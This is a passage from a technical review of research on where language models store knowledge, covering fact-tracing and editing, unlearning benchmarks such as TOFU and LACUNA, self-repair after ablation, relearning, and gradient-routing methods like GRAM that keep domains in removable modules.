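Layers that bring back the answer carry information about the fact. Average tracing results had guided the choice of layer for ROME, the method for overwriting facts. Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing also predicts the best layer to edit for each fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly, and replaced each with a falsehood at several layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

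At the layer that ROME edits by default, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer except the last, so there was little variance to explain within a layer. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing the true answer without inserting a false one. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Their main result also held for GPT-2 XL.

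They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. If so, a successful edit doesn't show that the edited layer held the fact. The result applies only partly to ablation, because deleting weights can't write a new answer into the model the way an edit can.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Capability Localization* that no current method can locate an individual fact. They reworded 1,000 facts and applied three localization methods to each version in GPT-J. For two wordings of the same fact, the neurons one method found overlapped by 37.3%, and the layers causal tracing found by 32.7%. (The paper's introduction gives different figures for the same methods.) Zeroing the selected neurons made the right answer less likely for 72.4% of facts, while zeroing the same number of random neurons did so for 82.6%. This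 comparison ignores the size of the change, so zeroing the selected neurons may still have caused larger drops.

Huang and colleagues conclude that capabilities, unlike facts, do have a location, because the neurons they found for a set of math problems overlapped by 96%. But scores averaged over a whole dataset will be steadier than scores from one sentence, wherever the knowledge is stored. Their formula also has no control, so it could select neurons that the model needs for every task. The experiments are good evidence that these methods are unreliable for single facts, but they don't show that facts have no location.

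### Unlearning in a region known to hold the facts

A mismatch between localization and editing might only mean that the localization was wrong. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by deciding in advance where in the model the facts would be stored. They studied unlearning, which means training a model further until it loses chosen information, using TOFU, a set of 4,000 question-answer pairs about invented authors.

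1. They trained all of a model's weights on 3,600 of the questions, which served as the control.
2. They picked 10% of the feed-forward neurons at random and trained the model on the other 400 questions, changing only those neurons' outgoing weights.
3. They made the model unlearn the 400 answers, once by changing only the same outgoing weights and once by changing only those of a different random 10%.

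If unlearning has to happen where the facts are stored, it should work better in the known region. The table shows the area under a curve of retention against forgetting, so higher values are better. WGA lowers the probability of the target answers, NPO and DPO treat them as examples of bad answers, and RMU scrambles the model's internal representation of the target text.

| Unlearning method | Llama-3.1-8B, known region | Llama-3.1-8B, other region | OLMo-2-7B, known region | OLMo-2-7B, other region |
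|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

None of the differences between regions is statistically significant. With five random seeds per condition, the experiment could have missed a small advantage, but the largest gap between regions is 0.007, while the choice of unlearning method changes the score by as much as 0.2. Lee and colleagues also trained each region to reproduce, layer by layer, the feed-forward outputs of the model from before it learned the 400 answers, and the wrong region came about as close as the right one.

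This is possible because further training can add a signal that cancels the stored one. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports that unlearning can produce neurons that suppress knowledge instead of removing it. A region can therefore suppress facts it never stored.

A mask can't add new weights to GPT-2, which makes cancellation harder. But Bayazit and colleagues searched over 42 million weights, and a mask chosen from that many might still create a canceling signal. Nobody seems to have checked whether the GPT-2 masks do.

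### LACUNA

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, built a larger test with a known answer. They added personal details of invented people to two language models, OLMo-2 with 1 billion parameters and OLMo-3 with 7 billion, and controlled which individual weights could learn them:

1. They divided 1,200 people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the weights. They left out the input embeddings, the normalization parameters and the last two blocks.
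2. They continued training the models on a mixture of ordinary text, text about the people, and questions and answers about them. For a passage about someone in a given group, they set the gradient to zero outside that group's 5%, so only those weights could change.
3. For ordinary text, they let every weight change.
4. They trained the last two blocks to answer questions in a fixed format, using 150 of the people as examples and reserving the others for the tests.

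Three of the groups are the target and three are the control, so the target details went into 15% of the eligible weights. The tests use only details, such as email addresses and phone numbers, that the model learned well enough to recite.

To score an unlearning method, Boglioni and colleagues rank the weights by how much the method changed them, or by how far it reversed the changes from the earlier training. The score (AUC) is the probability that a random weight from the 15% ranks above a random one from elsewhere, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They try several rankings and report the one most favorable to the method.

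They tested three existing methods. SimNPO trains the model against the target answers. MemFlex uses gradients to choose which matrices to change. AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME, edits feed-forward layers that earlier tracing work had singled out. For comparison, they added OracleGrad, which is given the correct 15% of the weights and changes only those, making the target answers less likely and the control answers more likely. The table shows the results for email addresses in the smaller model. The last two columns give the percentage of tokens in the correct answers that the model still predicted.

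| Method | AUC | Target answers | Control answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2 | 58.8 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8 | 98.0 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7 | 100.0 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6 | 100.0 |

No existing method scored above 0.516 on any of the four kinds of detail in either model. SimNPO still suppressed most of the target answers, so it can hide a fact without changing the weights that learned it much more than other weights. It also did more general harm than OracleGrad. Removing email addresses from the larger model lowered MMLU accuracy by 28.8 points with SimNPO and 1.5 points with OracleGrad.

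The low AUCs are weaker evidence against localization than they seem. The gradient for a weight depends on the activation coming into it and the error signal at its output, not directly on whether earlier training was allowed to change it. A weight inside the 15% is therefore about as likely to get a large gradient during unlearning as one outside it in the same matrix. A method that selects whole layers or matrices can't beat chance either, because the random weights are spread evenly over all of them. LACUNA thus tests whether methods can find a pattern that follows none of the model's own structure.

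Boglioni and colleagues also tried storing the details in whole neurons and heads, and the models memorized them about equally well. They chose scattered weights for the benchmark because that approach works with any architecture. A version with whole neurons would be a fairer test of methods that search for neurons.

OracleGrad's resistance to recovery is more informative than its high AUC, which follows from its instructions. The researchers retrained the unlearned models on other people's details, then prompted them repeatedly to see which of 100 target people's details came back. OracleGrad leaked the fewest email addresses, but SimNPO did equally well on phone and license numbers.

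Boglioni and colleagues take this as evidence that precise unlearning is more robust. But OracleGrad differs from the other methods in both its training objective and the weights it changes, and they didn't run the same objective on a different 15% of the weights. Lee and colleagues did run that kind of control and found no advantage for the right region, though they didn't test whether the facts could be recovered. The two results are compatible if changing any region can hide a fact but only changing the right one can remove it.

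LACUNA is probably weak evidence about where ordinary models store facts. When the researchers gave each group only 1% or 2% of the weights, neither model memorized enough details to be useful. At 5% both did, but less well than when all the weights could be trained. Ordinary training can change every weight on every passage, so there is no obvious reason for a fact to end up in such a small part of the model. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that memories may not be very localized in ordinary models and suggest confining sensitive knowledge to chosen parts during training.

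### When the location is right but the intervention isn't

Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, found that even near-perfect localization can be a poor guide to choosing where to unlearn a fact. They added synthetic facts to Qwen2.5-7B by known routes. Their localization score identified the route with an AUC of 0.98, but it matched the better place to unlearn for only 17 of 36 facts.

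The explanation seems to be that one intervention nearly always worked better, and where the fact was stored hardly mattered. Training the added LoRA matrices worked better than changing the model's own weights for 35 of the 36 facts. If half the facts had entered by each route, as the pairs in the experiment suggest, even a perfect localization score would have matched the better intervention only about half the time.

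When Qian and colleagues also compared ways of choosing weights for unlearning facts derived from TOFU, random weights gave better results than the weights with the highest storage scores under both unlearning objectives. Lee and colleagues had found the same for three published localization methods. In Llama-3.1-8B, the methods scored between 0.491 and 0.525, and random neurons scored 0.529.

### Evidence that location helps

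Other studies report clear gains from choosing the right parts. In *CLUE*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier methods failed because they grouped together neurons with different roles. They build one circuit for the target and another for the control, and determine whether each component needs all of its inputs or just one. They then translate the circuits into a logic problem in which the target circuit must fail and the control circuit must keep working.

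If the target needs neurons A and B together, while the control needs only B, removing A disables the target and preserves the control. A is then a "forget" neuron and B is a "retain" neuron. If the target could use either A or B, both would have to be removed, and B would be a "conflict" neuron because the control needs it too. CLUE trains forget neurons only to lose the target, leaves retain neurons unchanged, and trains conflict neurons both to lose the target and to preserve the control.

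Chen and colleagues report that CLUE produces better forgetting and retention than existing localization methods on hazardous knowledge and harmful responses, while changing fewer weights. They compare it with four other localization methods and three general unlearning methods, but not with a random selection of equally many neurons. CLUE also trains in two stages with different losses, which may account for some of the gain. The logic puzzle selects neurons by what happens when they are removed, so if it works, it shows that some parts of the model are better places to intervene, not that the knowledge is stored there.

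*Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* (Torkzadehmahani et al., 2025) also reports that a better choice of weights improves the trade-off between unlearning and accuracy. Its method retrains only the critical weights, using only the data that the model should keep. This result and CLUE's suggest that location matters for unlearning at least sometimes. Lee and colleagues' result may depend on methods that train directly against the target answers, since these can build a canceling signal anywhere.

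The best evidence that specific weights store knowledge comes from *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025). They looked at which words individual weight vectors promote and collected hundreds of vectors that each seem to encode one concrete concept. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their effect while the model ran. Ablating the vectors directly removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to prompts designed to bring it back.

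Hong and colleagues identified the vectors by their content before testing the effect of removing them. The GPT-2 masks lack this independent evidence, because the search selected weights by the effect of deleting them. But Hong and colleagues started from vectors with a recognizable meaning, so their results don't show that most knowledge is stored in such vectors.

### Self-repair

Ablation can make weights seem to hold knowledge they don't, but it can also make a part look less important than it is, because later parts may compensate for its loss. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this self-repair in Chinchilla 7B, using 1,209 prompts that ask for facts. It compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the score of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that score falls when the layer is ablated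 and later layers can respond.

For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be larger because later layers also lose an input they may need. After the researchers ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its contribution. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score, also lowered it less. In the middle of the model, these responses made up for about 70% of the loss, so ablating a layer that directly adds 1.0 to the score would lower the score by only about 0.3. Since Chinchilla was trained without dropout, this self-repair can't simply be a response to parts being switched off during training.

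*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text, in models from several families, including GPT-2 small and medium. The effect was incomplete, varied a lot from one token to the next, and sometimes left the score higher than before the ablation.

They estimate that perhaps 30% of the repair comes from normalization, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the model reads it. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so everything else is divided by a smaller number and ends up larger. Suppose the right word has a score of 10 and a head contributes 0.5 of it. Without normalization, deleting the head would leave 9.5. If the deletion also makes the divisor 2% smaller, the score becomes about 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, which recovers nearly two fifths of the loss even though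 no other part of the model has changed what it does.

A search that tests components one at a time can miss whole components because of self-repair. GPT-2 small has three main heads for naming the person who receives an object, and eight known backup heads that matter more when the main three are ablated. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) first ranked the other 141 heads by the damage from ablating each one in the intact model, which identified the backups with an AUC of only 0.60. Ranking the heads by how much more they mattered after the main three were ablated raised the AUC to 0.94.

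A trained mask has an advantage here because it is scored on the combined effect of all its deletions, so it can remove a main path and its backups together. This may be one reason the GPT-2 masks contain so many weights per fact. Some of those weights may therefore contribute little to recalling the fact in the intact model.

Apparent repair may not always be a response to damage. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) traces much of it to counterweights, parts that already oppose the ablated component in the intact model. Suppose one head adds 3 to the right word's score and a later head subtracts a third of whatever the first adds, so together they add 2. Deleting the first head also removes the opposition, so the score falls by 2 rather than 3, although no backup has taken over. In the task with the two people, all seven heads that followed the study's proposed rule were counterweights.

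If a backup takes over, ablation understates what the removed part normally does. But if a component that was counteracting the head does so less once the head is removed, the drop of 2 fairly measures the head's net contribution, and the direct effect of 3 overstates it.

### Relearning

Self-repair happens within a single run of the model, without changing its weights. Further training can undo more of the damage. Lo and colleagues trained several models to mark names in text, removed the half of all neurons that responded most specifically to place names, and retrained the models on the same task. The table shows the F1 score for all names, which combines the share of names found with the share of marked words that are correct and has a maximum of 1.

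| Model | Neurons removed | Before | After removal | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2 | Place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2 | Random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT almost completely lost the skill and regained most of it after two passes through the training data. In DistilGPT2, a smaller version of GPT-2, removing the place-name neurons did much less harm than removing random ones. By the usual standard for necessity, the search had failed to find the neurons the model depended on. Lo and colleagues say they expected random removal to do more harm, but that expectation is hard to reconcile with the claim that the selected neurons were the critical ones.

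After retraining, neurons in earlier layers had come to represent the concept. Many of them had responded to related words before the pruning, and they still did. A model can therefore relearn a concept in neurons other than those that originally represented it.

That doesn't show that the original knowledge survived the pruning, because the retraining data contained the names the model had to recognize. GPT-2's recovery on CommonsenseQA doesn't show it either. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) found that pruned Qwen models for math and code regained much of their accuracy after fine-tuning. In the smaller code model, versions with 10% or 15% of the parts removed scored higher after fine-tuning than the version with 5% removed, so the size of a deletion is a poor guide to how much a model can recover.

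Retraining on unrelated material is a stronger test, because it can't teach the missing facts again. LACUNA used other people's details for this reason, and information about the target people still came back. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examined how this happens in networks that learned a set of logical clauses. After erasing one clause, the researchers trained the network on others, and the erased clause returned. Nearly all of the change in the weights ran directly opposite to the erasure, which random disturbance would not explain. The clauses shared features, so training on some of them restored the others.

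One could test this in GPT-2 by holding the masked weights at zero and training the remaining weights only on the control facts. If the model again completed "A house is a" with "building", the masked weights can't have been the only place the association was stored. If it didn't, the result would be ambiguous, because the fact might be gone or the training might have failed to make it accessible again.

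## Models trained to keep a domain in a removable part

Nobody knows where GPT-2 stores its facts, so researchers can't check whether a mask picks out the right parts of the model. Several groups have instead trained models to keep one domain in a part chosen in advance. In LACUNA, Boglioni and colleagues did this by spreading personal details across randomly chosen weights. In the models below, the part is a group of whole neurons, sometimes with attention heads. Deleting it shows what ablation does when a model has a module to remove.

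### Gradient routing

Most of these models use a technique that Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced in *Gradient Routing* (2024). In ordinary training, any batch of text can change any weight. Gradient routing multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the data, so text from a chosen domain mainly changes the part of the network assigned to it. The model still uses the whole network to make predictions.

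Cloud and colleagues tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They targeted every story that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, which made up a fifth of the data.

1. They added new neurons to some layers.
2. They trained the model from scratch. On selected tokens in the target stories, they lowered the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, so that the new ones did most of the learning.
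3. They deleted the new neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on the other stories to repair the damage.

A larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, shows why retraining was necessary after the deletion. Training routed 20 tokens related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 nats on biology text and 1.94 on ordinary web text. The ablation was therefore not selective, even though training had put virology in those neurons. The rest of the network had presumably come to rely on them. After some retraining on both kinds of text, the loss remained 0.18 nats higher on biology and 0.03 higher on web text. That comparison is uneven because the biology retraining used only two documents.

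When Cloud and colleagues left the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation, the gap on biology barely changed, so the neurons had also taken in related knowledge. They call this absorption. Once some neurons have features that help predict virology text, they also reduce the error on unlabeled virology text, which leaves the other weights less to learn from it.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, made the reserved part easier to remove by switching it off during training on some of the control text, so the rest of the model had to learn to work without it. They also measured absorption in a model whose training data included 144 million tokens of unlabeled Spanish. After ablation, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish, less than 1% as many.

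They then removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, using medicine, chemistry and environmental science as closely related controls. Their method removed more biology than leaving biology articles out of the training data did. It also removed more than leaving out all four subjects did, and harmed the other three less. However, it made training on general knowledge 5% to 6% less efficient.

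### How GRAM divides the learning

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several domains at once in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. For each specialist domain, their method, GRAM, adds a group of neurons called an auxiliary module to every feed-forward layer. The rest of the network, including the attention layers and embeddings, is the core. A feed-forward layer's output is the core's output plus the outputs of whichever modules are on.

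| Batch | What runs | What training updates |
|---|---|---|
| General text | The core, sometimes with one random module | Everything that runs |
| Text from a specialist domain | The core and that domain's module | The module always, the core some of the time |

After training, one removes a domain by leaving out its module.

In the experiments on real data, the core was trained on half of the batches of specialist text. This helps the core and the modules work together, but it also puts some of the domain knowledge in the core.

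Running random modules on general text addresses two problems that Cloud and colleagues found in small story models. If the modules had never run on general text during training, general performance suffered when one was on. When one always ran on general text, the core came to depend on it, and general performance fell sharply once all the modules were off. Running one some of the time avoided both problems.

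### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues score each model by how much ordinary training would give the same performance. They train a baseline model on all the data, record its loss on each domain during training, and fit a curve to the results. The compute ratio is the training step at which the baseline reached the tested model's loss, divided by the step that corresponds to the baseline's final loss.

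Suppose the baseline's loss on virology after s steps is 10 × s^(−0.1), so its final loss after 10,000 steps is 3.98. Without its virology module, a GRAM model has a loss of 4.27, which the baseline reached after about 5,000 steps, so the compute ratio is 5,000/10,000, or 0.5.

That doesn't mean half the knowledge is gone. In this example, perplexity is only a third higher than the baseline's. A model trained without virology papers can still predict many of their words from general English and other science. Removal is therefore complete when the ratio reaches that of a model trained without the domain, which is well above zero.

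### What deleting a module removes

The first experiment used two million children's stories on 48 topics and models with 26 million parameters. Four topics had modules, and the other 44 formed the general data. The table shows compute ratios averaged over five configurations, each keeping one of those four topics or none.

| Method | General topics | Kept topic | Removed topics |
|---|---|---|---|
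| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

Data filtering trains a separate model for each configuration and leaves the unwanted topics out of its training data. LoRA trains a model on general topics only, then adds a small adapter for each special topic. MaxEnt starts with a trained model and trains it further to be as uncertain as possible about the removed topics, much as the suppression loss does in the GPT-2 search.

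One GRAM model came within 0.02 of the filtered models on every measure. In one test, a story opened with a boy hearing a strange whirring outside his house. The model continued with a small glowing alien when the module for aliens was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields without it.

The second experiment used models with 800 million parameters, trained on web text, code and scientific papers. The specialist domains were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, each making up 0.25% of the data. The general data included scientific papers in the same format, so a module couldn't gain much from learning what a paper looks like. As before, deleting a module had nearly the same effect as never training on its domain, and general performance stayed near the baseline. In a few sentences examined word by word, the loss rose mainly on specialist terms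 such as "fission" and hardly at all on ordinary words.

The modules also worked together. With all four on, a combination never used in training, the model predicted virology text as well as with the virology module alone. LoRA adapters did worse in every category when all of them were active.

Roland and colleagues also trained the models further on the removed domains. The MaxEnt models regained most of what they had lost, which suggests they probably still contained much of the knowledge. GRAM models resisted recovery about as well as filtered models.

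### Missing labels and larger models

GRAM did better than filtering when Roland and colleagues hid half the labels. They used models with 400 million parameters and let every module run and learn on the unlabeled text. With all the modules deleted, GRAM's compute ratio on the specialist domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. Those two methods treated unlabeled text as general, so they trained the main model on half the material they were supposed to keep out. GRAM's general performance was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

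Absorption would explain the difference, but the researchers haven't tested that directly. They also hid labels at random, but real labeling errors probably cluster in certain kinds of text. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question.

In a third experiment, they trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, using more data for the larger ones. The compute ratio on removed domains fell as the models grew, for both GRAM and filtering. They suspect that small models improve on specialist text mostly by learning general language, which deletion leaves in place, while large models also learn more of the subject. However, the ratio compares each model with a baseline of the same size. In absolute terms, the larger models still predicted the removed domains better than the smaller ones.

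The evidence is weaker for the largest models, with only one run each at 2 and 5 billion parameters. GRAM's unusually high score on the kept domain at 5 billion parameters seems to come from a change in how training combined batches.

### Removing a single article

The facts in a GPT-2 target set are much narrower than virology. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) worked closer to that scale by making each of about six million Wikipedia articles removable. Each feed-forward layer of their 1-billion-parameter model has 500 neurons that are always on and a pool of 8,000 others. A random-number generator seeded with an article's title picks which 100 of the pool neurons run on that article.

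The shared neurons can learn an article's facts, but training on every other article also changes those neurons. The article's own set of neurons gets much less interference. The model therefore tends to store facts found only in that article in the article's set, and facts that recur elsewhere in the shared neurons.

To remove an article, Ghosal and colleagues ran the model with the set belonging to the article most similar to it. The model lost most facts unique to the removed article but kept facts that also appeared elsewhere. Its results closely matched those of a model retrained without the article.

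With these numbers, each neuron in the pool is used for about 75,000 articles, so a search for neurons dedicated to one article would find none. But two articles share only one or two of their 100 neurons on average, so knowledge can be removable as a combination of neurons even when each neuron has many other uses.

### When the domains are less entangled

If domains share much of their structure inside a model, removing one should do more harm to the others. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested this in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* by changing the model while keeping the data and unlearning methods fixed.

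They trained six models with 254 million parameters on the same Wikipedia text. The models used Shilov and colleagues' method for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps, and ordinary training before that. They wanted only to vary how far biology was separated from other topics, so they didn't delete the reserved part. They measured the separation by comparing each model's final-layer representations of biology articles with those of other articles. The separation grew with the share of steps that used the method, and the largest increase was between 40% and 60%.

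They then applied three unlearning methods to every model and compared the damage to other topics at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4 nats. With two, WGA and RMU, the damage was about four times smaller in the most separated models than in the ordinary one. With the third, which trains on the control text while pushing the weights away from their original values, the damage was 1.3 times smaller, and the error ranges overlapped. RMU did so little damage to other topics in every model that the fourfold difference was tiny in absolute terms.

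This is good evidence that the harm done by removal depends partly on how the model is organized. The evidence that entanglement is the cause is weaker because, as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge, the special training may have changed other things too. The training also concentrates biology in known neurons, so the location of the knowledge changed along with its entanglement. Location seems the less likely explanation, because Lee and colleagues found no advantage in unlearning facts where they were stored. Each level of separation also had only one trained model, and the six models fell into two clusters, so the result is closer to a comparison of two groups than to a smooth trend.

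### Comparison with parts found in ordinary models

Without the module, GRAM does about as well on the domain as the filtered models, which were trained on data that excludes it. The GPT-2 experiments have no such benchmark for testing necessity. Bayazit and colleagues showed that applying their masks harms the model's knowledge of the target facts more than random deletion does, but not how much of that knowledge remains.

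Training rewards selectivity in both cases, so the comparison is more informative for parts that nobody trained to be selective. Armstrong and colleagues found only weak selectivity for academic subjects, while Han and colleagues found stronger selectivity for kinds of reasoning. GRAM and the Wikipedia experiment show that a transformer can keep an academic subject largely separate with little downside. If ordinary models mix subjects together, the cause must be how they are trained, because the architecture allows separation.

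The two cases differ most in uniqueness. A GRAM module has a known location before training starts. In GPT-2 small, masks for the same facts overlapped no more than masks for different facts. None of these studies ran the GPT-2 search on a GRAM model, which would show how many of the deleted weights lie in the right module. If the search missed a module known to exist, its unstable results in GPT-2 would be weak evidence about whether GPT-2 has modules.

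The four GRAM modules also nearly pass the test for independence, since turning on the other three left virology unchanged. The LoRA adapters show that training parts separately doesn't guarantee independence. The figures for combined masks in GPT-2 are too uncertain to compare.

A GRAM module isn't sufficient by itself, since it only adds to what the core computes. Roland and colleagues also tested an older design, DEMix, which gives each domain its own feed-forward networks and has no shared core. Its compute ratio on kept story topics was only 0.18, because each part had to learn basic language from a small share of the data. A part that stores knowledge of virology may therefore need the rest of the model for English, so failing the test for sufficiency is only weak evidence that it doesn't store that knowledge.

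All the models trained from scratch in these studies are small by current standards. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, have since used gradient routing in adapters added to frozen models with up to 32 billion parameters, but to isolate unwanted behavior rather than a body of knowledge. GRAM also requires someone to choose the domains and label at least part of the text before training, so its success doesn't show that an ordinary model would divide its knowledge the same way. Roland and colleagues measured only how well the models predict text, not how well they answer questions or carry out tasks. They also haven't worked out how to instruction-tune a GRAM model, or train it further to follow requests, which could strengthen or weaken the separation.
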